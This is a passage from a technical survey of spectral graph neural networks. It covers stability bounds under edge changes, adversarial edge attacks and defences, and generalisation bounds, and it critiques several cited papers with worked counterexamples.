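On the three-node path without self-loops, ReLU turns the normalised Laplacian's highest pattern, $(1,-\sqrt2,1)$, into $(1,0,1)$, which is half of the lowest pattern plus half of the highest. The opposite signal, $(-1,\sqrt2,-1)$, becomes $(0,\sqrt2,0)$, which contains the same amount of the lowest pattern. The same happens for any signal $x$ that has only high frequencies, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = (x+|x|)/2$. All the new low-frequency content comes from $|x|$, which is the same for $x$ and $-x$. Without biases, one can therefore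 tell from the low frequencies after one ReLU that a high-frequency pattern was present, but not what its sign was.

The film test does not show a benefit from this recovery either. The prediction error on the original graph was 0.84 for a linear filter, 0.84 for the ordinary network and 0.83 for the penalised one, with standard deviations of about 0.15. Gama and colleagues attribute GNNs' better performance over linear filters to their combination of stability and detail, but there was almost no difference in accuracy in this experiment.

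### Graphs of different sizes

Levie, Huang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transferability of Spectral Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* that small changes in a graph are a problem only for filters with a separate multiplier for each eigenvector, such as the early ones of Bruna and colleagues. They are answering a common objection to spectral networks, that a filter trained on one graph should fail on another because a tiny change in a graph can completely alter its eigenvectors. In a triangle, for instance, many eigenvectors have frequency 3/2, and a slight change in the edge weights singles out two of them. A smooth response gives these two almost the same multiplier, so the filter hardly changes.

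Levie and colleagues treat two graphs as comparable if both sample the same continuous space, like two meshes of one surface. Let $\varphi$ be a pattern of that space with frequency $\lambda$, evaluated at the nodes of a graph with Laplacian $L$. If the slope of $g$ is never larger than $c$, then

$$\|g(L)\varphi - g(\lambda)\varphi\| \le c\,\|L\varphi - \lambda\varphi\|.$$

This follows from expanding $\varphi$ in the eigenvectors of $L$. A component at frequency $\lambda'$ contributes an error of $|g(\lambda')-g(\lambda)|$ on the left and $|\lambda'-\lambda|$ on the right, and the first is at most $c$ times the second. The worst-case bound for signals with many patterns has an extra factor, the square root of the number of frequencies involved. Levie and colleagues do not know whether this factor is necessary.

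On the Citeseer citation graph and a coarser copy of it, a low-pass and a high-pass filter, both with slopes of at most 1, satisfied the inequality for all the patterns tested. In this theory, a gentle high-pass filter has the same guarantee as an equally gentle low-pass filter, although low-pass filters are often regarded as the robust ones. When Levie and colleagues randomly removed edges, added edges or deleted nodes in Cora, the errors of low-, middle- and high-pass filters grew roughly in proportion to the change in the Laplacian.

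They also trained two networks, each with about 10,000 parameters, on digit images at a single fine resolution and tested them at coarser resolutions. The spectral CayleyNet lost accuracy more slowly than MoNet, which learns weights for nearby nodes directly. The two networks differ in too many ways to attribute this to the filter response alone. In *An Experimental Study of the Transferability of Spectral Graph Networks*, Nilsson and Bresson (2020) also reported good results for spectral networks on tasks whose graphs vary in size and connectivity.

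The assumption of a shared space is natural for meshes and images, but much less so for citation networks, where Levie and colleagues have to postulate a continuum of papers. They call the theory of Gama and colleagues restrictive because it covers only changes that scale all edge weights by nearly the same factor. That criticism applies to a version of the bound without the $\sqrt n$, not to the one given above.

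### Which edges matter

The size of a change also depends on where the edges are. Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2021), in *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters*, start from bounds of the form

$$\|g(L') - g(L)\| \le C\,\|L'-L\|$$

for the normalised Laplacian or the corresponding propagation matrix. Here $C$ is 1 for one GCN aggregation step, $K$ for SGC with $K$ steps and $\alpha$ for the low-pass filter $1/(1+\alpha\lambda)$. They then bound $\|L'-L\|$ by the largest total change in any row of the matrix, which they can express through node degrees.

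Deleting an edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ adds $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$ to the total for each node. The remaining edges of both nodes gain weight, which also adds to the total. If all nodes involved have 100 neighbours, the total for $u$ is about 0.015. If they have two neighbours, the total is 0.71, or 47 times as much. The bound is therefore smallest when the changed edges join high-degree nodes and do not cluster around any one node.

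Kenlay and colleagues changed 10% of the edges in synthetic graphs of 100 nodes and measured how much the output of the filter $1/(1+\lambda)$ changed. On graphs with widely varying degrees, the output changed least when the edges were chosen to keep the row totals small. This was not the case on graphs whose nodes all have similar degrees. The bounds were loose, especially on graphs with a few large hubs. The experiment supports the claim about edges, but it used only one filter and so doesn't test the effect of filter shape.

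Such bounds can become loose, as the one for SGC does, because the constant grows with every step while the actual change levels off. In the first-order formula, the link between the smoothest pattern and a pattern with $\mu = 0.9$ changes in proportion to $(1-0.9^K)/(1-0.9)$, which never exceeds 10. The full response is therefore more predictive than the single constant that the bound takes from it.

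### The average change instead of the worst

All these bounds concern the signal for which the output changes most, and real features may be nothing like it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, therefore calculate the average change over random signals. Let $G = g(L') - g(L)$ be the change in the filter and let $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ record how the features of different nodes vary together. Then

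$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Gx\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(G\,\Sigma\,G^\top\big).$$

This is an equality, and it depends on the distribution only through $\Sigma$. For example, when the path becomes a triangle, the average squared change is $(g(3)-g(1))^2$ times the average energy of the signals in the pattern $(1,0,-1)$. If the two end nodes always have equal features, the output does not change, even for a very steep filter.

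The formula also gives different results for the filters $A$ and $L$, although both reach only direct neighbours. If one edge between $u$ and $v$ appears or disappears, the average squared change in the output is $\mathbb{E}[x_u^2] + \mathbb{E}[x_v^2]$ for $A$ and $2\,\mathbb{E}[(x_u-x_v)^2]$ for $L$. Adding or removing an edge between nodes with similar values therefore barely affects the output of $L$.

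Zhang and colleagues give an upper bound on the squared change in the output of a multilayer network, but the bound as stated is missing a factor. A counterexample uses two groups of 100 nodes, with every node joined to all the nodes in the other group. The network applies the filter $A/100$ in ten layers, with ReLU and all weights equal to 1. After one edge is removed from each node, each layer shrinks a constant positive signal of unit length by 1%, so the output's length falls from 1 to $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$, a squared change of 0.009. The stated bound is only $10 \times 0.01^2 = 0.001$. Multiplying it by the number of layers gives 0.01, which is large enough in this example. The same factor arises in general from squaring a sum of ten contributions.

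#### Output change and accuracy

Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy, which most stability studies leave out. They trained networks on Cora and then changed 1,000 edges, chosen at random, to make the worst-case output change large, or to make the average output change large. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the size of the output change in brackets. The GIN is a simplified version.

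| Edge changes | GCN | SGC | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 80.3 | 74.9 |
| Random | 78.3 (93) | 78.1 (136) | 71.8 (974) |
| For a large worst-case change | 78.5 (97) | 78.3 (151) | 73.8 (16,901) |
| For a large average change | 77.9 (106) | 77.5 (160) | 56.7 (43,565) |

The theory correctly predicts that GIN is the least stable. GIN's approximate response falls by the average degree for each unit of frequency, while the GCN's falls by less than 1. The average was also a better guide than the worst case, since the edges in the last row did the most damage to all three networks.

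But a larger output change did not always mean a larger loss of accuracy. Changing the worst-case edges moved GIN's output 17 times as far as changing random edges, but reduced its accuracy less. On MUTAG, a set of 188 molecular graphs, changing the edges chosen for their average effect moved GIN's output more than three times as far as changing random ones, yet accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 70.5% for random edges. A classifier's prediction changes only if the output crosses a decision boundary, and none of these formulas includes that boundary. Even a tight bound on the output would therefore not reliably predict accuracy.

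### Edges chosen by an adversary

An adversary can target the decision boundary directly. Entezari and colleagues (2020) give the best-known spectral account of such attacks in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*. They found that a successful attack on GCNs mainly affected the small singular values of the graph's matrix, and that rebuilding the graph from only its largest singular values removed much of the damage.

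It is tempting to read this as low-pass filtering, but low rank is not low frequency. The singular values of the normalised adjacency matrix are $|\mu| = |1-\lambda|$. The small ones belong to frequencies near 1, in the middle of the range, while the large ones belong to frequencies near 0 *and* near 2. On the three-node path without self-loops, the singular values are 1, 0 and 1, so a rank-two approximation keeps the smoothest and the most oscillating pattern. (For the unnormalised adjacency matrix, the correspondence is exact only if all degrees are equal.)

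This defence is a filter with response $1-\lambda$ where $|1-\lambda|$ exceeds a threshold and 0 elsewhere. The response jumps at the threshold, so its slope is unbounded there and the stability theorems give no guarantee. If a frequency moves even slightly across the threshold, the output changes abruptly. The defence worked because the attack's effects happened to fall in the part of the spectrum that the filter removes, and an attacker who knows about the filter can avoid that part.

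In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic and colleagues (2022) adapted attacks to seven popular defences, including the low-rank one, and found that most of the defences gave little or no improvement over an undefended network. Good results against an attack that isn't adapted to the defence are therefore weak evidence of robustness, whatever the filter's shape.

#### Even filters

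EvenNet, which Lei and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses only even powers of the propagation matrix, so its response is symmetric around frequency 1. The reasoning is that a friend's friend and an enemy's enemy are both likely to be friends. On the CSBM, one averaging step multiplies the class gap by $2h-1$, which is 0.6 at $h=0.8$ and $-0.6$ at $h=0.2$. Two steps multiply it by 0.36 in both cases, so a classifier trained on one graph still works on the other. Lei and colleagues reported that EvenNet transferred better between homophilic and heterophilic graphs than filters with all powers, and that it outperformed existing defences against attacks on the edges.

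The symmetry helps if homophily crosses ½, but most attacks don't need to go that far. If an attack lowers $h$ from 0.8 to 0.6, the gap after one step shrinks by a factor of three, from 0.6 to 0.2, while the gap after two steps shrinks by a factor of nine, from 0.36 to 0.04. The even filter is then less protected than an odd one, apart from what the node's own features provide. EvenNet was not among the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked.

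#### A comparison from 2026

*Convex-Concave Quadratic Spectral Filtering for Graph Neural Networks* (Yan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares several filters on WikiCS under a fixed attack that makes the graph less homophilic. The paper's model, DCQ-GNN, combines quadratic filters for different frequency ranges with the unfiltered features, using learned weights that differ from node to node. FAGCN is an attention network that can give neighbours negative weights. The figures are accuracies in percent.

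| Model | No change | 1% of edges | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.0 | 75.7 | 67.6 | 60.6 |
| GAT | 84.2 | 81.8 | 74.7 | 68.1 |
| FAGCN | 83.6 | 79.2 | 72.2 | 62.9 |
| BernNet | 83.8 | 77.0 | 74.4 | 71.9 |
| JacobiConv | 83.1 | 80.2 | 76.9 | 69.7 |
| DCQ-GNN | 85.5 | 84.3 | 80.4 | 77.6 |

The GCN has the simplest filter in the table and lost the most accuracy at 10% changes, which counts against Guo and colleagues' idea that simple filters protect stability. BernNet lost almost seven points of accuracy at 1% changes and only five more between 1% and 10%. The steepness of its filter does not obviously explain this pattern.

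Yan and colleagues attribute their model's robustness to the response $2\lambda-\lambda^2$, in which they believe a two-step term cancels the direct influence of a false neighbour. But this response equals $1-(1-\lambda)^2$, which has no one-step term to cancel. Suppose an attack adds a false edge between nodes $u$ and $v$, after which every node has ten neighbours. Let $v$ and its other neighbours have the feature 1, while $u$ and all other nearby nodes have 0. One step of plain propagation shifts the value at $u$ by 0.1. The quadratic response shifts it by −0.09, almost as much in the opposite direction.

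The combination $(1-\lambda)-(1-\lambda)^2$ would cancel most of the influence and leave a shift of 0.01. The model's middle-frequency filter has this response at one setting of its parameters, so cancellation is possible, but this is not the filter used in the proof. The unfiltered features could also explain the robustness, because changing edges does not affect them. Yan and colleagues removed each component in turn, but only on the unaltered graph, so we cannot tell from their results which one protects the network. The attack also did not adapt to the models, which is the weakness Mujkanovic and colleagues had identified.

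#### Filters learned under attack

Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, learned a robust filter response by exposing networks to harmful edge changes during training, so that the filter coefficients and weights adjusted to them. They also kept the test nodes out of training. In earlier studies of this kind, those nodes were present during training, so a network could look perfectly robust by memorising the clean graph.

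Networks with learnable filters, such as GPR-GNN, became considerably more robust, while those with fixed aggregation gained much less. The learned coefficients also differed in interpretable ways from those of ordinary training. This is the best evidence that the filter's response matters against an adversary, because the attacks targeted the trained networks. It does not confirm the stability bounds, which favour flat responses and by which a fixed, gentle filter would seem safer. It also does not isolate the effect of the response, because the weights changed along with the coefficients. Giving an ordinarily trained network the robust coefficients and retraining only its weights on clean data would show how much of the protection comes from the filter.

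## Whether spectral quantities explain generalisation

The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's loss on unseen nodes or graphs and its training loss. Unlike theories of stability to graph changes, theories of generalisation usually keep the edges fixed and vary which nodes supply the training labels. Several of these theories lead to a spectral quantity, but the quantity differs among them.

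### The largest eigenvalue

Verma and Zhang (2019), in *Stability and Generalization of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied a one-layer network, $\sigma(g(L)X\theta)$. They used algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained network changes when one training example changes. If no single example changes the network much, the network cannot have memorised its examples, so the generalisation gap must be small.

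The proof follows two copies of the network that train on data differing in one example. At most steps both copies see the same example, and the difference between their weights grows by at most a constant factor. Occasionally they see the differing example, which adds a new difference. Let $g_{\max}$ be the filter's largest absolute eigenvalue, $n_{\mathrm{tr}}$ the number of training examples and $T$ the number of training steps. The loss at any node then changes by at most

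$$\frac{C\,g_{\max}^2}{n_{\mathrm{tr}}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1+c\,g_{\max}^2\big)^{t-1},$$

where $C$ and $c$ depend on the step size, the loss and the activation. Verma and Zhang conclude that $g_{\max}$ must not grow with the graph. If it doesn't, the bound on the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n_{\mathrm{tr}}}$ for a fixed number of steps.

A star with one hub and $m$ leaves shows how normalisation helps. The largest eigenvalue of its adjacency matrix is $\sqrt m$, and the corresponding eigenvector is the signal that is $\sqrt m$ at the hub and 1 at each leaf. A star with 10,000 leaves therefore has $g_{\max} = 100$. With the normalised adjacency matrix, $g_{\max} = 1$ for a star of any size.

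The eigenvalue is only a stand-in, however. What enters the proof is the largest value that aggregation can produce at a node. Verma and Zhang bound it by $g_{\max}$ on the assumption that the features in each neighbourhood have a total squared size of 1. For filters that are not symmetric they define $g_{\max}$ as the largest singular value. On the star, these quantities rank the filters differently:

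| Filter | Largest absolute eigenvalue | Largest singular value | Largest value at a node if no feature exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | $\sqrt m$ | $\sqrt m$ | $m$ |
| $D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$ | 1 | 1 | $\sqrt m$ |
| $D^{-1}A$ (row averaging) | 1 | $\sqrt m$ | 1 |

Verma and Zhang count random-walk filters, which use row averaging, as stable because the eigenvalues are bounded. But their own definition requires the singular value, which grows as fast as that of the plain adjacency matrix. Row averaging is still safe, because an average never exceeds the largest of its inputs.

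The bound is also far too large to use. In their experiments, Verma and Zhang trained for 100 passes over the data, one example at a time. With 140 training nodes, that would be 14,000 steps, and even if $c\,g_{\max}^2$ were only 0.01, the last term of the sum would be about $10^{60}$. They call their bounds pessimistic because the measured gap levelled off during training.

On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, the filter $A + I$ produced a much larger generalisation gap than the normalised filters, as predicted. But all the networks used the same step size, and the bound depends on the step size and $g_{\max}^2$ only through their product, so larger eigenvalues have the same effect on it as a larger step size. Dividing $A + I$ by its largest eigenvalue would remove that effect without changing the relative weights the filter gives to different frequencies. Without this control, the experiment supports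 a claim about the filter's scale but does not test the effect of its shape. The theorem also excludes ReLU, because its slope jumps at zero, and treats overlapping neighbourhoods as independent examples.

### Fitting random noise

*Generalization Bounds for Spectral GNNs via Fourier Domain Analysis* uses a five-step argument to bound how flexible a class of networks is, without considering the training process.

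1. Give every node a random number $\xi_i$ from a standard normal distribution. The Gaussian complexity of a class of networks is
$$\mathcal G = \frac1n\,\mathbb E\,\sup_f \sum_{i} \xi_i f_i,$$
where $f$ runs over the outputs that the class can produce. It is large if some network in the class can match almost any noise. The gap is at most $\mathcal G$ times $\sqrt{\pi/2}\;n^2/\big(n_{\mathrm{tr}}(n-n_{\mathrm{tr}})\big)$, plus terms that do not depend on the network. On Cora with ten labels per class, the multiplier is about 50.
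2. The graph Fourier transform is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), and rotated standard normal noise is still standard normal noise. The complexity is therefore the same for the outputs and for their Fourier coefficients, where a filter only multiplies.
3. Write the filter in a polynomial basis, $g(\lambda_i) = \sum_j \theta_j P_j(\mu_i)$ with $\mu_i = 1-\lambda_i$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g(\lambda_i)^2$ is at most $\|\theta\|^2 a_i$, where $a_i = \sum_j P_j(\mu_i)^2$ is the basis's amplification at that frequency.
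4. Let $E_i$ be the energy of the node features at frequency $\lambda_i$. For one linear layer whose weights have spectral norm at most $s$ and whose filter coefficients have norm at most $b$,
$$\mathcal G \le \frac{s\,b}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i a_i\,E_i}.$$
5. With $k$ linear layers, the factor $s\,b$ becomes a product over the layers and $a_i$ becomes $a_i^k$. Depth thus raises the amplification to a power, and the frequencies where it is largest come to dominate the sum.

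The last step holds only for linear networks. A nonlinearity moves energy between frequencies, so the nonlinear bound uses $E_i$ in the first layer and the largest amplification over all frequencies in every later layer. It also has a leading factor of $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$. If each node's features have a fixed size, the sum under the root grows in proportion to $n$, so the bound does not shrink as the graph grows.

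#### What the basis contributes

The three-node path without self-loops illustrates how to read the bound. The signal $(4,0,0)$ has energies 4, 8 and 4 at frequencies 0, 1 and 2. Suppose training produces the filter $2\lambda-\lambda^2$, which keeps only the component at frequency 1. All three bases below can express this filter, but with different coefficients.

| Basis of degree 2 | Amplification at 0, 1, 2 | $\sum_i a_iE_i$ | Norm of the coefficients | Bound on the output's length |
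|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of $\mu$ | 3, 1, 3 | 32 | 1.41 | 8.0 |
| Chebyshev | 3, 2, 3 | 40 | 0.71 | 4.5 |
| Bernstein | 1, 0.375, 1 | 11 | 2.00 | 6.6 |

The true length is 2.8. The Chebyshev basis gives the tightest bound for this filter because it needs the smallest coefficients, even though it has the highest maximum amplification of the three. The paper advises designers to start from a basis with a low maximum amplification. That advice makes sense only if the coefficients have the same norm in every basis, and there is no reason to expect that after training.

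The same factors bound the network's sensitivity to changes in its input features. This sensitivity, measured by the spectral norm of the Jacobian, is at most the product, over all layers, of the weight norm, the coefficient norm, the largest slope of the activation and $\sqrt{\max_i a_i}$. For two-layer networks with powers of $\mu$ up to degree 10, the bound was 1.0 to 2.0 times the true norm on Cora and 1.3 to 4.0 times on Chameleon. On Cora it also reproduced a spike in sensitivity at degree 7.

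#### Correlation with the measured gap

The bound on the gap is much less accurate. For a seven-layer GCN it is around $10^5$, while the cross-entropy loss from guessing among Cora's seven classes is about 1.9. An earlier bound by Esser and colleagues (2021), which uses a different norm of the propagation matrix, reaches $10^{14}$ at the same depth.

A bound whose absolute value is useless can still rank networks correctly, and the evidence for this bound's ranking is better. Across bases and degrees, the correlation between the bound and the measured gap for two-layer nonlinear networks was 0.86 on Cora, 0.85 on the large citation graph ogbn-arxiv and 0.36 on Chameleon. With only the norms of the weights and coefficients, the correlation dropped to −0.19 on Cora and −0.53 on Chameleon. The paper infers that the spectral term is crucial. The worked example suggests a more modest reading,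 since coefficient norms from different bases are not comparable until the amplification puts them on a common scale, and the norms alone would therefore be expected to fail.

Chebyshev networks tended to have both the highest bounds and the largest gaps. Their amplification is fairly flat across the spectrum. At degree 10, it is 6 at frequency 1 and 11 at both ends, compared with 1 and 11 for powers of $\mu$. This flatness makes the bound depend less on which frequencies carry the features' energy, but it does not make the bound small.

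### A penalty on the filter's gain

The bound suggests a penalty to add to the training loss,

$$\frac{\|g(S)H\|^2}{\|H\|^2} = \frac{\sum_i g(\lambda_i)^2E_i}{\sum_i E_i},$$

where $H$ holds the features that enter the filter and $E_i$ is now their energy. It is the filter's average squared response, weighted by the features' energy. The test used four datasets, ten random splits of each and ten training labels per class. The table shows how the penalty changed accuracy, in percentage points, and then the gap in the loss. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

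| Basis | Chameleon | Squirrel | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of $\mu$ | +0.60, −2.94* | −1.11*, −3.32* | −2.99*, −0.12* | −1.85, 0.00 |
| Legendre | +1.52, −2.49* | +2.83*, −0.25 | −0.17, −0.16* | +1.42, +0.07* |
| Bernstein | +1.65*, +1.32* | +4.79*, −2.15* | +0.63, −0.10* | −0.17, −0.01 |
| Chebyshev | +1.53, −0.86 | +3.31*, −2.68* | +0.59, −0.10* | +0.31, −0.07* |

The accuracy gains with the Chebyshev basis ranged from 0.31 to 3.31 points, but only the gain on Squirrel was significant. With powers of $\mu$ on Cora, the gap shrank significantly, but accuracy fell by 2.99 points. Across the table, a smaller gap went with higher accuracy in nine of the sixteen cases, while in six the gap and accuracy rose or fell together.

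A network can have a small gap by doing equally badly on training and test nodes. One that gives all classes the same probability, for example, has a gap of zero. The gap also depends on confidence. Suppose a two-class network classifies every training node and 80% of the test nodes correctly, and the scores of the two classes always differ by 10. Its gap is 2.0. Dividing all scores by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but reduces the gap to 0.2. On Squirrel, the penalty cut the Chebyshev network's gap from 2.77 to 0.09, but test accuracy was only 31%, so the network can hardly have fitted its training labels better than the test labels. According to the paper, its bounds "are not direct predictors of test accuracy".

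The architecture may also explain the mixed results. The filter sits inside a residual connection, so a penalty that pushes $g$ towards zero pushes the whole network towards a perceptron. That could help on Squirrel, where a simple filter may do harm, and hurt on Cora, where the graph is very useful. Including a perceptron in the same table would have shown whether this happened. The penalised networks also had a separate search for the learning rate, dropout and other settings, so the penalty was not the only thing that changed.

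### Perturbing the weights

PAC-Bayes bounds start from a different idea. If a classifier still works after random changes to its weights, the exact weights cannot contain much information about the training set. Yi (2026), in *Topology-Aware PAC-Bayesian Generalization Analysis for Graph Neural Networks*, applied this to the classification of whole graphs. For a network with $k-1$ graph layers and a final average over the nodes, one of his bounds contains the factor

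$$\frac1n\big\|S^{k-1}\mathbf 1\big\|^2,$$

the share of a constant signal's energy that survives $k-1$ rounds of aggregation. For a GCN this is 1 if all degrees are equal and smaller otherwise. The effect is slight: on a star with 100 leaves and self-loops it falls towards 0.75, and because the bound takes a square root, the bound itself falls by at most 13%.

Yi's bound also replaces the width of the layers in earlier bounds by the number of classes, which is a larger improvement. The proof of this improvement has a gap, though, because it assumes that removing ReLU can only make the output more sensitive to the weights. A counterexample is the three-node path with self-loops, the signal $(1,0,-1)$ and one layer with a single weight $w > 0$. Aggregation gives $(w/2, 0, -w/2)$, so without ReLU the average is zero for every $w$. With ReLU the average is $w/6$, which does depend on $w$. ReLU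 can block one of two terms that would otherwise cancel, so the improvement needs another argument.

Yi also gives a bound with an explicitly spectral factor, built from powers of the largest $|\mu|$. This eigenvalue is always 1 for the GCN's propagation matrix. In the bound's tightest form, the factor is therefore 1 on every graph and at every depth, so it cannot explain why one GCN generalises better than another. Yi offers looser versions that emphasise low or high frequencies as a diagnostic, but reports no experiments with them.

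### Slopes, weak homophily and high degrees

Many generalisation bounds get worse as graphs get larger, although larger graphs usually help in practice. Wang, Cervino and Ribeiro (2025), in *A Manifold Perspective on the Statistical Generalization of Graph Neural Networks*, avoid this by assuming that the graphs are sampled from a manifold, a smooth continuous space. Their bound falls linearly with graph size on a logarithmic scale. It grows in proportion to the filters' spectral continuity constants, which limit how quickly the response can change with frequency. They conclude that a network must give up some ability to distinguish frequencies to generalise well. This is the trade-off between stability and detail again, and the assumption of a shared space resembles the one Levie and colleagues made.

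A filter's slope and gain are different properties. The filter $g(\lambda) = 5$ has zero slope but multiplies the energy of every signal by 25, while $\cos 50\lambda$ is very steep but never amplifies a signal. A theory based on gain would penalise the first filter, and a theory based on slope would penalise the second.

Liu returned to algorithmic stability in *Theoretical Analysis of Spectral Graph Neural Networks* and connected it with homophily. She found that spectral GNNs generalise well on graphs with strong homophily or strong heterophily but poorly when the structure is weak, and that a higher polynomial degree makes generalisation worse under some conditions. *Generalization Bounds for Spectral GNNs via Fourier Domain Analysis* reports that a related 2025 paper by Liu and Wang proves its bounds for a single layer with a filter of the form $S^k$, on average over CSBM graphs.

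The calculation for averaging on the CSBM makes both findings plausible. Averaging multiplies the class gap by $(2h-1)^k$, which has the same magnitude at $h = 0.1$ and $h = 0.9$. At $h = 0.6$, this factor falls from 0.2 for $k=1$ to 0.008 for $k=3$, and the smaller gap can outweigh the reduction in noise.

Liu also confirms the suspicion about Verma and Zhang's approach. Her stability bounds are vacuous because small differences accumulate over the training steps. PAC-Bayes bounds that treat filter coefficients and weights separately were much tighter on real graphs.

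### A conflict between smoothness and generalisation

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Making Classic GNNs Strong Baselines Across Varying Homophily*, argue that a deep GCN must either oversmooth or generalise badly. They start from a bound on the distance between the features after $k$ layers and the smooth subspace,

$$\mathrm{dist}\big(H^{(k)}\big) \le \big\|W^{(1)}\cdots W^{(k)}\big\|\;|\mu_2|^k\;\mathrm{dist}\big(H^{(0)}\big).$$

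Since $|\mu_2|^k$ goes to zero, the weights must grow to keep the features apart. The norm of the product of the weight matrices is claimed to be the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs. A large constant means poor generalisation, so the network cannot both keep the features apart and generalise well.

As stated, the inequality is false for ReLU networks. The two-layer GCN that turned $(2,0,-2)$ into about $(0.5, 0.82, 0.5)$ is a counterexample. Its weight matrices, $(1,-1)$ and the column of two ones, multiply to zero, so the inequality implies that its output lies exactly in the smooth subspace, but it does not. Replacing the norm of the product with the product of the norms corrects the inequality and gives Oono and Suzuki's theorem.

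The repaired argument is weaker than "dilemma" suggests, because how much the weights must grow depends on the graph. With $|\mu_2| = 0.9$, they must grow by a factor of 2.9 for ten layers and 38,000 for a hundred. On Cora, where $|\mu_2| = 0.9964$, the factors are 1.04 and 1.43.

The conflict is also avoidable, at least in a linear network. Multiplying $S^k$ by $|\mu_2|^{-k}$ restores the second pattern to full strength and enlarges only the smoothest one. If the network subtracts the smoothest pattern first, no signal's norm increases, so the Lipschitz constant is 1 and the second pattern keeps its full strength. The argument also assumes a link between the Lipschitz constant and generalisation, but multiplying all weights of a ReLU network without biases by ten greatly increases the constant and leaves every predicted class the same.

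Gu and colleagues propose a network that transforms each hop separately and then learns how to combine the hops, and they report that it outperforms 30 baselines. But combining hops also makes the filter more flexible, so we can't tell from the network's accuracy whether the supposed conflict limited the other networks.

### Exact predictions instead of bounds

Shi, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks*, regard complexity bounds as the wrong tool because such bounds are typically vacuous and few describe how the graph and the features interact. Like Duranthon and Zdeborová, they used the replica method to calculate the test error itself on a large CSBM graph. They also had to conjecture that replacing the binary adjacency matrix with a Gaussian random matrix would not change the result. Simulations with 5,000 nodes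 agreed with the predictions.

The network is linear, with predictions $AXw$ fitted by least squares to labels of $+1$ and $-1$. Let $\gamma$ be the number of nodes per feature, $q$ the number of *labelled* nodes per feature and $\rho$ the strength of the signal in the features. The strength of the graph's signal turns out to be $\kappa = (2h-1)^2d$, the quantity that decides whether one step of averaging helps. Without regularisation and for $q>1$, the formula of Shi and colleagues becomes, in this notation,

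$$\text{test error} = \frac{q}{q-1}\cdot\frac{\gamma+\rho}{\gamma+\rho+\kappa(1+\rho)}.$$

The second factor is the combined benefit of the graph and the features. The first factor grows very large as $q$ approaches 1, where there are just enough parameters to fit every label exactly and the fitted weights become extremely unstable. The error falls on either side of this peak, a pattern known as double descent. Between the first descent and the peak, additional labels increase the error.

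With $\gamma = 5$ and $\rho = \kappa = 1$, the squared error peaks when 20% of nodes are labelled. It is 4.5 with 24% labelled, 1.5 with 40% and 1.0 with 80%. Predicting zero for every node would also give an error of 1.0. Raising $\kappa$ to 4 lowers the error at 40% from 1.5 to 0.86.

Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Cora has 1,433 features and 2,708 nodes, so the peak should come when about 53% of the nodes have labels. A one-layer network did show double descent there. Texas has 1,703 features and only 183 nodes, so $q$ never reaches 1. Accuracy on Texas fell almost steadily as the number of labels grew, as the theory predicts. Strong regularisation removes the peak, and edge noise makes it more pronounced.

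#### Negative self-loops

Homophily and heterophily of equal strength give the same error in the formula because $\kappa$ contains the square of $2h-1$. Self-loops break this symmetry. If neighbours mostly belong to the other class, their sum has the opposite sign to the node's own feature, so adding the two cancels part of the signal. Subtracting the node's own feature, which amounts to a self-loop of weight −1, avoids this. In the earlier example with $h = 0.1$, ten neighbours and $\sigma = 2$, the error was 10% without self-loops and 15% with them. Self-loops of weight −1 lower it to 9%.

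Adding $cI$ to the normalised adjacency matrix changes its response at frequency $\lambda$ from $1-\lambda$ to $1+c-\lambda$. For $c = -0.5$, the response is 0.5 at frequency 0 and −1.5 at frequency 2, so the filter now favours high frequencies.

On real heterophilic graphs, negative self-loops helped only slightly. The best one raised the accuracy of a two-layer GCN from 75.8% to 76.3% on Chameleon and from 67.2% to 68.6% on Squirrel. For FSGNN, a stronger network that selects among features from several hops, the gains were 0.7 and 0.2 points. All four gains were smaller than the variation between splits (1.0 to 2.1 points). The theory predicts gains, but these results alone would not establish the effect.

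### Which quantities track the gap

Of the quantities compared with measured generalisation gaps, the feature energy weighted by the basis's amplification has the best record, but only when multiplied by the learned norms. It ranked networks well on two citation graphs and poorly on Chameleon. The largest eigenvalue separates unnormalised filters from normalised ones, but it can't distinguish between GCNs because it is 1 for all of them. Experiments in the manifold analysis support the slope of the response, but nobody seems to have compared slope and gain on the same networks. The spectral gap $\lambda_2$, which is important for oversmoothing, appears in Gu and colleagues' argument only through an assumption about Lipschitz constants.

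These results suggest that the number of hops is not all that matters, since generalisation gaps differed consistently between bases even though filters of the same degree reach the same neighbours in every basis. The results do not fully support the spectral view either. The bases can also express the same responses, so the differences must come from which response training finds and how large its coefficients are. One can measure the coefficient norms only after training, so a bound that depends on them is of limited use for choosing a filter in advance.

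A more basic limitation is that the bounds don't directly account for how the labels are arranged on the graph. Randomly shuffling Cora's labels leaves the graph, the frequencies, the energy of the features and the amplification of the basis unchanged, although no network can then predict the test labels better than chance. The bound can change only through the learned norms. The formula of Shi and colleagues changes directly, because shuffling sets both $\kappa$ and $\rho$ to about zero and the predicted error rises to $q/(q-1)$, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere. The bounds omit the spectral quantity that matters most in this model, which is how far the labels' average frequency, $2(1-h)$, lies from 1.
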